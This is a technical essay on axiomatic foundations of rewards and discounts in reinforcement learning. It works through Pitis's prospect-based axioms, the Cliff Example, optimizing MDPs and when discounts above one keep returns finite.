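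Under dynamic consistency, if the business owner would rather sell half her stake and then hire a manager than sell half and then run the business herself, she should still prefer to hire the manager once she has sold. This applies to her ranking after the sale but before she learns which state it has led to. The axiom allows a plan that is better on average to be worse in some of those states.

Horizon continuity is a mild form of impatience. Suppose an agent does not discount and can collect a prize of 10 whenever it likes. Waiting n steps and then collecting is worth 10 for every n, but waiting forever is worth 0. The utility of waiting n steps therefore does not approach the utility of waiting forever as n grows, so the axiom fails.

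Pitis uses this axiom to show that if an optimal policy exists, some optimal policy applies the same rule at every step. Suppose Π is optimal. Whatever state the agent reaches after the first step, restarting Π is at least as good as continuing with it. By dynamic consistency, using Π's first rule once and then restarting Π is therefore at least as good as following Π throughout. Repeating the argument shows that the agent can use the first rule for any number of steps before restarting Π and lose nothing. Horizon continuity extends this to using the first rule forever.

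### The recursion for plans

Pitis's Theorem 3 states that there are a reward r(s, a) and a positive discount γ(s, a), which he writes Γ(s, a), such that for every state s, action a and later policy Π

U(s, aΠ) = r(s, a) + γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)].

Here U is the utility of a prospect, and the expectation is over the next state s′.

The proof fixes s and a and varies only the later policy Π. The plan aΠ doesn't specify what the first step's rule prescribes in states other than s, but these prescriptions make no difference under the irrelevance axiom, so U(s, aΠ) depends only on Π. U(s, aΠ) ranks the later policies before the action, and E[U(s′, Π)] ranks them after it. Dynamic consistency makes these rankings agree, including on mixtures of policies, since policies may randomise. As in the trajectory proof, two expected utility functions that rank every mixture alike can differ only by a positive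 factor and a constant, so U(s, aΠ) = r(s, a) + γ(s, a)E[U(s′, Π)], where γ(s, a) > 0.

The proof uses the "exactly when" in dynamic consistency, which excludes a discount of 0 just as strict memorylessness does. It does not use horizon continuity.

### The older theories behind the axioms

Pitis based dynamic consistency on similar axioms from the 1970s. One source is Matthew Sobel's 1975 work on ordinal dynamic programming, which ranks policies without assuming that each step earns a numerical reward. According to Pitis, Sobel used similar axioms to prove the result about optimal policies that apply one rule at every step. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) continues this line of work. It uses only the order of preferences to study when an optimal policy exists, without assuming a reward function or a Markov environment.

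The other source is the timing of information. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, gave axioms for people who care when a lottery is resolved. Someone may want an exam result today instead of next month, even if she can do nothing with it in the meantime. No single utility function of the payoffs can represent such a preference. Kreps and Porteus (1979), in *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming*, extended the theory to strategies in sequential problems. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) distinguish this purely psychological preference from the practical value of learning one's future income early, which helps with planning.

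Pitis compares prospects to Kreps and Porteus's lotteries because both leave uncertainty unresolved, but his theorem rules out caring for its own sake about when that uncertainty is resolved. The proof treats a mixture of two plans as a single plan that contains a random choice, so tossing a coin before the action must be exactly as good as tossing it afterwards. Expected utility over whole streams of consumption has the same property, as Chew and Epstein (1989) note, because only the joint probabilities of the consumption levels affect the ranking. Changing from trajectories to prospects therefore makes no difference on this point.

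### Can the discount depend on the next state?

In Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's theorem, a transition includes the next state, so the discount may depend on it. The discount may also depend on the next state in White's formalism. Bowling and colleagues mostly write transitions as pairs of an observation and an action, but their theorem holds for any countable set of transitions, including ones that contain the next state. Only Pitis's discount must be the same for every next state. The following example, which is not in his paper, shows that this restriction comes from dynamic consistency.

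An action earns no reward and leads to state x or state y with equal probability. The discount is 1 if it leads to x and 0 if it leads to y. The agent can follow either Π or Ω afterwards.

| | Π | Ω |
|---|---|---|
| Utility starting from x | 4 | 3 |
| Utility starting from y | 0 | 8 |
| Average after the action, before the agent learns the state | 2 | 5.5 |
| Utility before the action, with discounts 1 and 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
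| Utility before the action, with discounts 1 and 0.1 | 2 | 1.9 |

Before the action, Π is better because nothing after y counts. After the agent acts but before it learns the state, Ω is better, which violates dynamic consistency. The same reversal occurs when the discount after y is 0.1 instead of 0.

More generally, let Δx and Δy be the differences in utility between the two policies in x and y, with discounts γx and γy. The ranking before the action depends on the sign of γxΔx + γyΔy, and the ranking after it depends on the sign of Δx + Δy. These signs agree for all Δx and Δy only if γx = γy. Dynamic consistency therefore requires equal discounts whenever later policies can change the utilities in x and y independently. If every policy has the same utility in y, as in a true end state, γy doesn't affect the ranking and can be absorbed into r(s, a).

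Averaging the discounts does not help. White shows that if the discount is random even when the state, action and next state are fixed, replacing it with its average does not change any values. In the example, the average discount is 0.5, which would make Π worth 1 and Ω worth 2.75 and so rank them in the wrong order. Averaging fails here because the discount and the later utility both depend on which state the agent reaches.

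It is debatable whether the reversal is irrational. Suppose that arriving in y through this action ends the task. An agent that has acted but not yet seen which state it reached should still ignore whatever follows y. Dynamic consistency rules this out, because Markov preference gives a prospect that starts in y the same utility however the agent got there. Pitis's internal states do not always remove the problem. With a discount of 0.1, arriving in y through this action makes everything afterwards matter a tenth as much but leaves the order of the policies unchanged. The construction groups trajectories by this order alone, so it does not separate this arrival in y from any other.

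There are two ways to allow the example while keeping preferences over plans. One is to weaken dynamic consistency to the one-way form from *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, which applies only when one plan is at least as good as another in every possible next state. Here Π is better in x and Ω is better in y, so the weaker axiom does not restrict the choice. Together with the rest of Pitis's assumptions, the weaker axiom still gives a recursion, because we can change the plan for one next state at a time and repeat the affine argument. Each next state then gets its own discount, which may be 0.

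The alternative is to add states. White places a hypothetical state between each action and its outcome and attaches the discount to that state. In the example, the agent would pass through x′ on the way to x and through y′ on the way to y. With discounts of 1 and 0.1, Ω is worth 3 in x′ and 0.8 in y′, an average of 1.9, and Π is worth 4 in x′ and 0 in y′, an average of 2. Π is now better both before and after the action. But an environment with n states and k actions may need kn² + n states in total, or 40,100 for 100 states and 4 actions. White gives this as one reason for attaching discounts to transitions instead.

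Pitis describes his result as a justification for "a slight generalization" of White's formalism. His discount is more general in that it may exceed 1, but it can't be 0 or, in stochastic environments, depend on the next state. The second restriction rules out Horde's termination functions, which depend on the state the agent arrives in. Bowling and colleagues repeat Pitis's claim and call White's discount "state-action dependent", though it also depends on the next state. Their theorem supports White's form better, since its discount can depend on the next state and has the same range as White's, from 0 to 1.

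### Which should preferences be about?

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh argue that trajectories are simpler. Their derivation adds one axiom to the usual four, while Pitis's, by their count, adds two axioms and an assumption. The count leaves out horizon continuity, which the recursion does not need. There are also only countably many finite trajectories, whereas pairs of states and policies form a continuum even in a tiny environment, because a policy can choose an action with any probability.

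Trajectories also let someone state a goal without describing the environment, which Bowling and colleagues consider important. A prospect is a policy followed from a given state, and its results depend on the environment, so preferences over prospects combine what someone wants with what is likely to happen. Suppose reaching x earns 10 and reaching y earns nothing. In Pitis's form, the reward for an action that leads to one or the other is 5 if they are equally likely and 9 if x has a 90% chance. The person wants the same thing in both cases, and a reward that depends on the next state would stay at 10 for x and 0 for y.

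The argument for using prospects is that they include the risks an agent takes. Someone can compare the climber's plans, including what she would do after a collapse, without deciding how to judge a lucky crossing. But this advantage is mostly in the premises. As Pitis explains in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, one can expand the recursion and assign each trajectory its discounted reward. The successful crossing then gets the same utility whether or not the climber had a plan for a collapse, and the plan matters only because it affects the average over all possible trajectories. Someone who thinks a good plan makes the successful crossing itself better must record the plan in the state under either theory.

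Pitis admits that prospects are also much harder to ask people about. An agent in an environment only chooses between prospects that start in its current state, but the theorem requires comparisons between prospects that start in different states. Pitis imagines making these choices behind a "veil of ignorance", an idea from John Harsanyi and John Rawls in which people choose without knowing what position they will occupy. The agent's designer is in a slightly similar situation, because she can set the agent's internal state but may not know exactly which past it corresponds to. Even so, Pitis sees no obvious way for people to express such preferences in practice.

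Lotteries over trajectories are hypothetical too, since no agent gets to choose between arbitrary trajectories at arbitrary odds. Pitis makes this complaint about earlier work in economics. He also notes that researchers who train agents from human preferences have asked people to compare actions, policies, and whole or partial trajectories, and he argues that none of these comparisons satisfies asymmetry without further assumptions. For recorded trajectories, at least some of these assumptions are easy to supply. A person can say which of two recordings she prefers if she is told whether to judge the outcome or the conduct.

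## What can a constant discount not express, and can different rewards make up for it?

Some preferences satisfy all the axioms but don't fit any constant discount, whatever the rewards are. Pitis shows this with a small example in which two transitions need different discounts. He also proves that, for any constant discount below 1, some reward makes the most preferred policy optimal, so the failure is in how the constant discount ranks the worse policies.

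### The Cliff Example

An agent walks along the side of a cliff forever. There are three parallel paths: high, middle and low. At each step the agent can stay on its path or jump down to the next one, but it can't climb back up. Nothing is left to chance, so each plan produces one trajectory. Pitis assigns these utilities:

| Starting path | Plan | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| High | Stay high forever | 50 |
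| High | Stay high for one step, then jump down twice | 60 |
| High | Jump down twice at once | 70 |
| Middle | Stay in the middle forever | 0 |
| Middle | Stay in the middle for one step, then jump down | 70 |
| Middle | Jump down at once | 80 |
| Low | Stay low forever | 100 |

Let a step along the high path have reward r and discount γ. Staying high forever is the same as taking one high step and then staying high forever, so 50 = r + 50γ. Taking one high step and then jumping down twice gives 60 = r + 70γ. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 10 = 20γ, so γ = 0.5 and r = 25.

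For a step along the middle path, staying forever gives 0 = r + 0γ, so r = 0. Staying for one step and then jumping gives 70 = r + 80γ, so γ = 0.875. The high step and the middle step therefore have different discounts, and the utilities uniquely determine both.

The table contains only one equation for each of the other three transitions, so many pairs of reward and discount fit. Pitis gives all three a discount of 0.9, with a reward of −2 for the jump from high to middle, −10 for the jump from middle to low and 10 for a step along the low path. These numbers determine the utility of every other plan. For example, waiting two steps on the high path before jumping has a utility of 55, and waiting three has a utility of 52.5. With longer waits, the utility approaches 50, the utility of never jumping. On the middle path, waiting two steps gives 61.25 and waiting three gives about 53.6, and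 the utility approaches 0 with longer waits. The preferences satisfy all of Pitis's axioms, including horizon continuity.

Pitis's Theorem 5 shows that the usual objectives with a constant discount also satisfy those axioms. But the Cliff Example shows that the axioms also permit preferences that no constant discount can represent, so the axioms alone don't justify a constant discount as the default in reinforcement learning. Pitis assigned the utilities in the example, so it is not evidence about how many people have such preferences.

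The discounts also correspond to choices between gambles. On the high path, waiting one step before jumping is worth 60, halfway between never jumping (50) and jumping at once (70), so the agent is indifferent between waiting one step and tossing a fair coin to decide whether to jump now or never. On the middle path, waiting one step is as good as a gamble with an 87.5% chance of jumping now and a 12.5% chance of never jumping. Under a constant discount γ, both probabilities of jumping now would have to equal γ. Changing the rewards can't remove this constraint, because the reward for the extra step cancels when we compare the plans. Each comparison involves only plans that start on the same path, so an agent could face both choices.

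### Matching the best plans reverses the others

Suppose we keep the discount γ constant and choose rewards that preserve the utilities of the best plans. On the high and middle paths, the best plan is to jump as soon as possible. A high step followed by the best plan must be worth 60, and the best plan from the high path is worth 70, so the reward for a high step is 60 − 70γ. Similarly, the reward for a middle step is 70 − 80γ.

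At γ = 0.9, these rewards are −3 and −2. An agent that stays on one path forever gets the same reward at every step, so its return is the reward divided by 1 − γ. Staying high forever has a return of −30, and staying in the middle forever has a return of −20. The true utilities are 50 and 0, so the model ranks the two plans in the wrong order.

| Constant discount | Stay high forever | Stay in the middle forever |
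|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 60 |
| 0.875 | −10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −30 | −20 |
| 0.99 | −930 | −920 |
| True utility | 50 | 0 |

The middle path is ahead by 10 in every row except the last, because the rewards differ by 10 − 10γ and dividing by 1 − γ always leaves 10. A discount of 0.5 gives the right utility for staying high but not for staying in the middle, and a discount of 0.875 does the reverse.

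The model with a constant discount of 0.9 also misranks two plans that are open to the same agent. An agent on the high path can stay there, or it can jump to the middle and stay there. With Pitis's numbers, staying high is worth 50 and jumping is worth −2. In the model, staying high is worth −30 and jumping is worth −20, so the model ranks jumping higher. This answers the objection that no agent ever chooses between starting high and starting in the middle.

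No rewards put all the plans in the right order under a constant discount below 1, even if we stop requiring them to match the exact utilities of the best plans. Jumping down twice from the high path is as good as spending one step in the middle and then jumping; both are worth 70. Putting a high step before the first plan gives 60, and putting a middle step before the second gives 61.25. Since the plans that follow are equally good and are discounted equally, the middle step must have the higher reward. But staying high forever is better than staying in the middle forever, which requires the high step to have the higher reward.

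### What makes the discount constant

Preferences that have a constant discount must satisfy one more condition, which can be stated without mentioning any particular number. The derivation is made here and does not come from the papers, although Bowling and colleagues prove one direction of it for the special case in which every discount is 1. For any two transitions t and t′ and any two futures A and B that can follow either of them,

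½(t·A) + ½(t′·B) ∼ ½(t·B) + ½(t′·A).

Both gambles contain the same two transitions and the same two futures, but they pair them differently. Under the affine recursion, the rewards of t and t′ appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

[γ(t) − γ(t′)] × [u(A) − u(B)] = 0.

If A and B differ in value, then γ(t) = γ(t′). Conversely, if all discounts are equal, the left side is always 0 and the indifference holds. So if preferences satisfy the recursion and any future can follow any transition, the discount is constant exactly when the agent is always indifferent to which future follows which transition in an even gamble.

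The business owner from the earlier example does care which future follows which transition. Selling half her stake has a reward of 2 and a discount of 0.5, and the repair has a reward of −1 and a discount of 1. In one possible future the business pays 10, and in the other it pays nothing. If the payment follows the sale and nothing follows the repair, an even gamble between the sale and the repair is worth ½ × 7 + ½ × (−1) = 3. If the payment follows the repair instead, the gamble is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 9 = 5.5. She prefers the payment to follow the repair because she then still owns the whole business.

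On the cliff, a high step and a middle step lead to different paths, so no future can follow both. The condition therefore has to compare differences. If A is better than B by as much as C is better than D, then t·A must be better than t·B by as much as t′·C is better than t′·D. Coin flips can express both comparisons. For example, an agent on the high path gains 20 by jumping down twice at once instead of staying forever. An agent in the middle also gains 20 if it swaps staying forever for a 25% chance of jumping at once and a 75% chance of staying forever. The condition fails because putting a high step in front reduces the first difference to 10, while putting a middle step in front reduces the second only to 17.5.

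### Additivity is stronger

A constant discount of 0.9 and a constant discount of 1 both satisfy the swap condition. To get a plain sum of rewards, in which the discount is always 1, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use an axiom called additivity. Take two trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ that end in the same state, futures L and M that start there, and any other lotteries N and K. Additivity requires that

p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N ≿ p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K

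exactly when the same comparison holds with τ₂ in place of τ₁. In other words, changing the shared beginning of L and M never changes which gamble is better, even though the gambles also differ in their other branch. If N and K are the same lottery, independence removes them from the comparison, and when one of the beginnings is empty the axiom reduces to memorylessness.

The proof that every discount is 1 takes a few lines. The gamble ½h + ½ε is the same as ½ε + ½h, so the agent is indifferent between them, where ε is the empty trajectory and h is a future with utility other than 0. Additivity allows us to put a transition t in front of the first branch on each side:

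½(t·h) + ½ε ∼ ½t + ½h.

In utilities, this becomes r(t) + γ(t)u(h) = r(t) + u(h), so γ(t) = 1.

Bowling and colleagues' Theorem 6.2 likewise states that, given the four axioms of expected utility, preferences satisfy additivity if and only if they satisfy Temporal γ-Indifference with γ(t) = 1 for every transition. Their proof that additivity implies γ(t) = 1 is incomplete, because it derives memorylessness and then cites Theorem 6.1, which only gives some positive discount. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's argument above supplies the missing step.

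Additivity is stronger than the swap condition because it compares beginnings of different lengths. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh mention an alternative axiom, which they trace to R. F. Meyer's 1976 work, that resembles the swap condition but lets t and t′ be trajectories of any length. If one transition can change places with two, a constant discount must satisfy γ = γ², so it is 0 or 1. If one transition can change places with none, the discount must be 1. An agent with a constant discount of 0.9 accepts swaps between beginnings of equal length but not of different lengths, because a longer beginning further delays what follows it.

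Additivity also implies that a better beginning followed by a better ending makes a better trajectory, which transition-dependent discounting does not guarantee. On its own, the sale is worth 2 to the owner and the repair −1, and she prefers a later payment of 10 to one of 9. Yet the sale followed by 10 is worth 2 + 5 = 7, while the repair followed by 9 is worth −1 + 9 = 8. This could not happen under a constant discount when both beginnings are one transition long.

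### Is a varying discount only notation?

The same preferences can sometimes have several descriptions, so different rewards might make the varying discount unnecessary. White considers one common objective, the average value of a policy over all states, weighted by how often the policy visits each state in the long run. With a constant discount γ, this average equals the policy's average reward per step divided by 1 − γ. The ranking of policies on this measure is therefore the same for every constant discount below 1, although the best policy from a particular starting state may still depend on γ.

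This is because the average counts each reward from many starting points. A reward has weight 1 from the step on which it arrives, γ from the step before, γ² from the step before that, and so on. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ) for every reward. With a varying discount, a reward's total weight depends on the discounts on the transitions leading up to it.

Suppose an agent repeats a cycle of two transitions forever, with a discount of 0.5 on the first and 1 on the second. If it earns 10 on the first transition and nothing on the second, its value is 20 before each transition, so the average is 20. If it earns the 10 on the second transition instead, its value is 10 before the first transition and 20 before the second, so the average is 15. Both policies earn an average reward of 5 per step, so a constant discount would give them the same average value. White's argument that the discount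 drops out therefore does not extend to discounts that vary.

### Rewards that reproduce the best policy

Pitis's Theorem 6 gives the strongest result in favour of a constant discount. Suppose an optimal policy exists that applies one rule at every step. Write U\*(s, a) for the utility of taking action a in state s and then following that policy, and U\*(s′) for its utility from the next state. Choose any constant discount γ from 0 up to but not including 1, and set the reward to

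R(s, a) = U\*(s, a) − γE[U\*(s′)].

Moving the last term to the other side gives U\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[U\*(s′)]. The optimal values of a Markov decision process (MDP) must satisfy this equation, so the original optimal policy is still optimal, and its values are its true utilities. Pitis calls the resulting MDP the "optimizing MDP" and shows that it is unique for each γ. For example, at γ = 0.9, its rewards for the high and middle steps are −3 and −2.

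If only the best policy matters, its values need not match either. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that one can make an agent follow a given policy that always takes the same action in the same state by giving a reward of 1 for that action and −1 for any other. Such a reward contains no information about how bad the alternatives are, since every wrong action gets the same reward of −1.

The optimizing MDP contains more information, but one has to solve the problem before writing it down. This is clearest when γ = 0, because the reward for each action is then the full utility of taking it and acting optimally afterwards. An agent that maximizes only its next reward therefore acts optimally, since that reward already includes the value of what follows.

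The rewards also depend on the environment. Suppose a new fence stops the agent from jumping from the middle path to the low one. From the high path, the best plan is now to stay there forever, which has a utility of 50, whereas jumping to the middle path and staying there has a utility of −2. But an agent that keeps the old rewards with γ = 0.9 values staying at −30 and jumping at −20, so it jumps.

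To correct this, the designer has to calculate a new optimizing MDP, in which the reward for a high step rises from −3 to 5 and the reward for a middle step from −2 to 0, even though what she wants has not changed. If she had specified the task with the original rewards and the discounts of 0.5, 0.875 and 0.9, she would not have needed to change anything.

### Why worse policies can still come out in the wrong order

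Pitis's Theorem 7 relates the true loss from a suboptimal policy to its loss in the optimizing MDP. For an environment with finitely many states, let u and v be lists of the true utilities and the values in the optimizing MDP, with one entry for each state. Let T be the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy π, let D be the diagonal matrix of the true discounts for the actions that π takes, and let I be the identity matrix. Then

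u\* − uπ = (I − DT)⁻¹(I − γT)(v\* − vπ).

Each entry of (I − γT)(v\* − vπ) is a one-step loss, the amount the agent loses by taking one action from π and then switching to the optimal policy. These losses are the same under the true preferences and in the optimizing MDP, because the optimizing MDP preserves the utility of every action followed by the best plan. The factor (I − DT)⁻¹ adds up the losses over all future steps using the true discounts, whereas the optimizing MDP uses γ.

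In the cliff example, an extra step lowers utility by 10 on either path, from 70 to 60 on the high path and from 80 to 70 on the middle path. If the agent stays on its path forever, the constant discount of 0.9 gives a total loss of 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 on both paths. The true discounts give a total loss of 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20 on the high path and 10/(1 − 0.875) = 80 on the middle path. So the true utilities of staying forever are 70 − 20 = 50 on the high path and 80 − 80 = 0 on the middle path, while the optimizing MDP gives 70 − 100 = −30 and 80 − 100 = −20.

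The error is much smaller near the optimum. If an agent in the middle stays with probability 10% at each step and otherwise jumps, its total loss is 1.096 with the true discount and 1.099 with a discount of 0.9. A policy that makes few serious mistakes has little future loss to discount, so the choice of discount hardly matters. This supports Pitis's suggestion that a policy that does better in the optimizing MDP tends to be truly better.

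However, he emphasises that the relationship isn't monotonic. Of two suboptimal policies, the one with the smaller loss in the optimizing MDP may have the larger true loss. The optimizing MDP can also undervalue or overvalue a policy, so one can't correct for this by assuming that it is always too pessimistic. It undervalues a policy if all the true discounts are below γ, as they are here when γ = 0.9, but when γ = 0.5 it values staying in the middle forever at 60 instead of 0.

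How much this matters depends on how good the agent is. Pitis thinks it could be serious, because general preferences may be so complex that no agent, human or artificial, ever finds the optimal policy. It also matters to someone who must choose between two partially trained agents, or who wants to know whether a small improvement is worth pursuing. It makes no difference to someone who can solve the task exactly in a known environment.

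### Turning the discount into a chance of stopping

One can keep the ranking of suboptimal policies by changing the transition probabilities instead of the rewards. In the formula for a policy's value, the discount only appears multiplied by a transition probability. Feinberg and Huang (2015), in *On the Reduction of Total-Cost and Average-Cost MDPs to Discounted MDPs*, use this to combine a state-action discount and a transition probability into a single "transition rate", γ(s, a) × P(s′ | s, a). The rates for one action add up to its discount instead of to 1, so the rates alone are enough to recover the discount, and dividing each rate by it gives the transition probabilities.

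If the discounts are at most 1, one minus the discount can be treated as the probability of stopping, as in Horde. *Minimax Weight Learning for Absorbing MDPs* (2023) adds an end state for this purpose and notes that, with a constant discount, the optimal policy stays the same. With a varying discount, the process stops after transition t with probability 1 − γ(t). Every policy keeps its value because the agent still receives the reward for the step on which it stops.

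We can also keep a constant discount below 1 and represent only the remaining discounting as a probability that the process ends. To describe the Cliff Example with a constant discount of 0.9, we let the process end after a high step with probability 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 44%, and after a middle step with probability 1 − 0.875/0.9, or about 3%. The other transitions already have a discount of 0.9 and need no change. Staying high forever is then worth 25/(1 − 0.9 × 0.556) = 50, staying in the middle forever is worth 0, and every other plan also has the right utility.

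This works only because it changes the environment. The real path doesn't end after 44% of high steps. If the designer has a simulator, she can add the endings. Otherwise the agent has to keep acting in the real environment and ignore everything after an imaginary ending, which wastes data. If stopping replaces the whole discount, half of the remaining runs on the high path end at each step, and only about one in a thousand lasts ten more steps.

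*Minimax Weight Learning for Absorbing MDPs* also points out that a learner knows γ in the discounted version, but in the version with stopping, γ is part of the environment and the learner generally has to estimate it from experience.

The opposite conversion is harder. An undiscounted process whose chance of stopping depends on the state does not generally correspond to a constant discount on the same transitions, as *Minimax Weight Learning for Absorbing MDPs* also notes. Feinberg and Huang still find a corresponding process with a constant discount below 1 if the expected total weight of all future steps is bounded for every policy. Their general condition lets this bound vary between states. Their method changes the transition probabilities and measures utility in a different unit in each state.

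The optimal actions are the same in the new process, so results about how quickly algorithms solve ordinary discounted problems also apply to the original. This helps someone who has the full model on a computer, but an agent that learns by acting can't choose its environment's transition probabilities.

### Carrying the discount in the reward or the state

Another exact conversion leaves the transition probabilities unchanged and multiplies each reward by the discounts of all earlier transitions before the agent receives it, so the return is a plain sum. On the high path, the agent would receive 25, then 12.5, then 6.25, and so on, for a total of 50. This preserves the return of every trajectory, whereas adding a chance of stopping preserves only each policy's average return.

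Bowling and colleagues take this approach when the goals belong to a designer who sends rewards to a separate agent. They prefer to keep the standard arrangement, in which the agent receives only one number, rather than have the designer send the discount as a second signal.

The disadvantage is that the reward now depends on the trajectory so far. With Pitis's numbers, an agent that starts on the low path receives 10 for its first step there. An agent that starts high and immediately jumps down twice receives only 8.1 for the same step, because it has already made two transitions, each with a discount of 0.9. If the agent can't see the weight, it can't tell why identical transitions earn different rewards.

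This reward is the change in utility at each step, so it satisfies the reward hypothesis trivially. But the affine recursion simplifies the reward, which depends on the past only through one number, the running product of the discounts.

Including the running product in the state can therefore restore a Markov reward. Each state becomes a pair (s, w), where w is the weight so far, and the transition t earns w·r(t) and changes the weight to w·γ(t). But the cliff, which had three states, now has infinitely many, because each further step along any path produces a new weight. An agent must learn that the low path with a weight of 0.81 requires the same behaviour as the low path with a weight of 1, though the two were a single state before the conversion. The state space stays small only in special cases. For example, if every discount is 0 or 1, the weight can only be 0 or 1, and a single absorbing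 state can represent all the states with weight 0.

White also objects that building discounts into the state makes it harder for learners to share code, features and computation. If several learners share one environment but have different discount functions, each needs its own enlarged process. She makes this point about the extra states that turn transition-based discounts into state-based ones, but it applies equally to running products and artificial stopping probabilities, because all three require changing the description of the environment when the task changes.

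A constant discount is therefore insufficient only if the states and transition probabilities are fixed, the reward can depend only on the current transition, and the designer needs to rank suboptimal policies as well as find the best one. Under those conditions, no rewards can reproduce the preferences in the Cliff Example. A constant discount is enough if the designer can add states or stopping probabilities, or needs only the best policy for one known environment.

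## Can a discount exceed one, and when is the total still finite?

A discount can exceed 1 on some transitions and the total will still be finite, as long as the weight of future rewards shrinks on average in the long run. With finitely many states, this can be tested exactly by checking whether the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the transition probabilities and the discounts is below 1. Memorylessness and dynamic consistency set no upper limit on the discount, so a limit has to come from an assumption about long or endless futures.

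### Bounded utility keeps discounts at or below 1

Pitis credits R. F. Meyer (1976) and L. G. Epstein (1983) with the usual argument for a limit on the discount. Both derived a recursion like his, but for preferences over trajectories. They assumed that the utility of trajectories is bounded above and below, and that the preferences cover arbitrary sequences of transitions.

The business owner's option to double her stake for 3 units has a discount of 2, so a difference of 10 between two futures becomes 20 if she doubles her stake first and 40 if she doubles it twice. In general, repeating a transition t n times multiplies the difference between two futures by γ(t)ⁿ. If γ(t) is above 1, the difference eventually exceeds any bound, so bounded utility requires γ(t) ≤ 1.

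Bounded utility is a strong assumption, though. When the discount is exactly 1, each repetition of t adds r(t) to the total, so bounded utility also requires r(t) = 0. That excludes a common kind of task, in which the agent receives an undiscounted reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal. Bowling and colleagues' theorem allows such tasks, so bounded utility can't be the reason for its upper limit of 1 on the discount.

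Pitis replies that his theory ranks prospects, not trajectories. A trajectory gets a utility only when someone adds up its discounted rewards, and his axioms don't require that sum to converge. He also replies that even if every possible trajectory must have bounded utility, the argument relies on trajectories that may be impossible. For example, a chess player can't play the opening pawn move e4 again and again, so it makes no sense to ask how good that would be.

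The reply about impossible trajectories is enough when the environment prevents the repetition. Suppose an agent can only alternate between a transition with discount 1.2 and one with discount 0.5. Every two steps multiply the weight of the future by 0.6, so all the agent's trajectories have bounded utility. But if the agent might repeat the first transition any number of times, however small the chance, some possible trajectories have enormous utilities. Then only the reply about prospects works, as in Pitis's own example.

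### A discount of 1.2 on a slippery path

In a variant of the Cliff Example, Pitis keeps the reward of 25 for a high step but raises its discount from 0.5 to 1.2 and makes the path slippery, so that half of all attempts to stay on it end with the agent sliding down to the middle path. Consider an agent that always tries to stay high and, once it has slipped, jumps to the low path at once. From the middle path that plan is worth 80, so the utility U of the whole prospect satisfies

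U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5 × U + 0.5 × 80) = 73 + 0.6U,

which gives U = 73/0.4 = 182.5.

The total is finite because the agent stays high only half the time, so each step multiplies the average weight of the next attempt by 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. Individual trajectories can still be worth far more than 182.5. If the agent slips on its tenth attempt, the trajectory is worth about 1,144, but this has probability 1/1,024. If it never slips, the sum of its rewards is infinite, but this has probability 0.

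Whether a discount of 1.2 is acceptable therefore depends on the environment. If someone repairs the path so that the agent stays on it 90% of the time, each step multiplies the weight by 1.08 and the total is infinite. The equation becomes U = 34.6 + 1.08U, which still has a solution, −432.5, but this is not the sum of the rewards. The total is finite only if the chance of staying is below 1/1.2, or about 83%. A designer who specifies a task without knowing the environment can't tell whether a discount above 1 will keep the total finite.

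### The test for finitely many states

For a fixed policy π, White writes P_{π,γ} for the matrix whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability of moving from s to s′ multiplied by the discount on that move, averaged over actions if the policy randomises. The nth power of this matrix contains the average product of the discounts over n steps, split by starting and final state. The sum of row s in that power is the average weight of a reward that arrives n steps after starting from s.

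The total is finite for every choice of rewards exactly when these weights shrink to 0, which happens exactly when the matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. For a matrix of this kind, the spectral radius is the factor by which the weight changes per step in the long run, starting from the state where the weight stays largest.

The weights may grow for a while before they shrink. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates this with a matrix that has 0.9 in both diagonal entries, 2 in the upper right and 0 in the lower left. Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so its powers converge to zero. But the upper right entry rises from 2 to about 7.7 by the ninth power, then falls to about 0.006 by the hundredth.

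For a case with two states, suppose the discount is 1.2 on every transition out of state x and 0.5 on every transition out of state y. At each step the agent stays where it is with probability p and otherwise moves to the other state. The matrix has rows

(1.2p, 1.2(1 − p)) and (0.5(1 − p), 0.5p),

and its eigenvalues λ solve λ² − 1.7pλ + 0.6(2p − 1) = 0.

| Chance of staying, p | Spectral radius | Total from x with a reward of 1 per step |
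|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.775 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 0.933 | 20.2 |
| 0.8 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.9 | 1.089 | infinite |

For every p in the table, the agent in the long run spends half its time in each state, so the average discount is always 0.85. The total becomes infinite at p = 0.8 because the agent then stays in x long enough at a time for the discounts of 1.2 to compound. The average discount determines whether the total is finite only when the next state doesn't depend on the current one, as at p = 0.5.

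### What Pitis's axioms imply about the spectral radius

Pitis does not assume a small spectral radius. In his Theorem 4, he derives it from horizon continuity by comparing a plan that follows policy π for n steps and policy Ω afterwards with one that follows π forever. Write M for the matrix of discounts and probabilities under π, and u for the list of utilities in each state. Unrolling the recursion n times for both plans and subtracting gives

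u(π for n steps, then Ω) − u(π) = Mⁿ[u(Ω) − u(π)].

The rewards of the first n steps are the same in both plans and cancel. By horizon continuity, the left side goes to 0 as n grows, so Mⁿ times any difference u(Ω) − u(π) also goes to 0. If scaling and adding these differences can produce any list of numbers, then Mⁿ must go to 0, so the spectral radius of M is below 1.

Pitis ensures this by assuming that the lists u(Ω) span the whole space, so that any list can be built from them. He then states that the differences must span it too, but the Cliff Example is a counterexample. An agent on the low path can only stay there, so its utility is 100 under every policy. The lists of utilities still span all three dimensions, but every difference between two lists has a 0 in the place for the low path, so the discount there is unconstrained. Pitis chose a reward of 10 and a discount of 0.9, but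 a reward of −100 and a discount of 2 fit equally well, since −100 + 2 × 100 = 100. With those values, the powers of M grow without limit.

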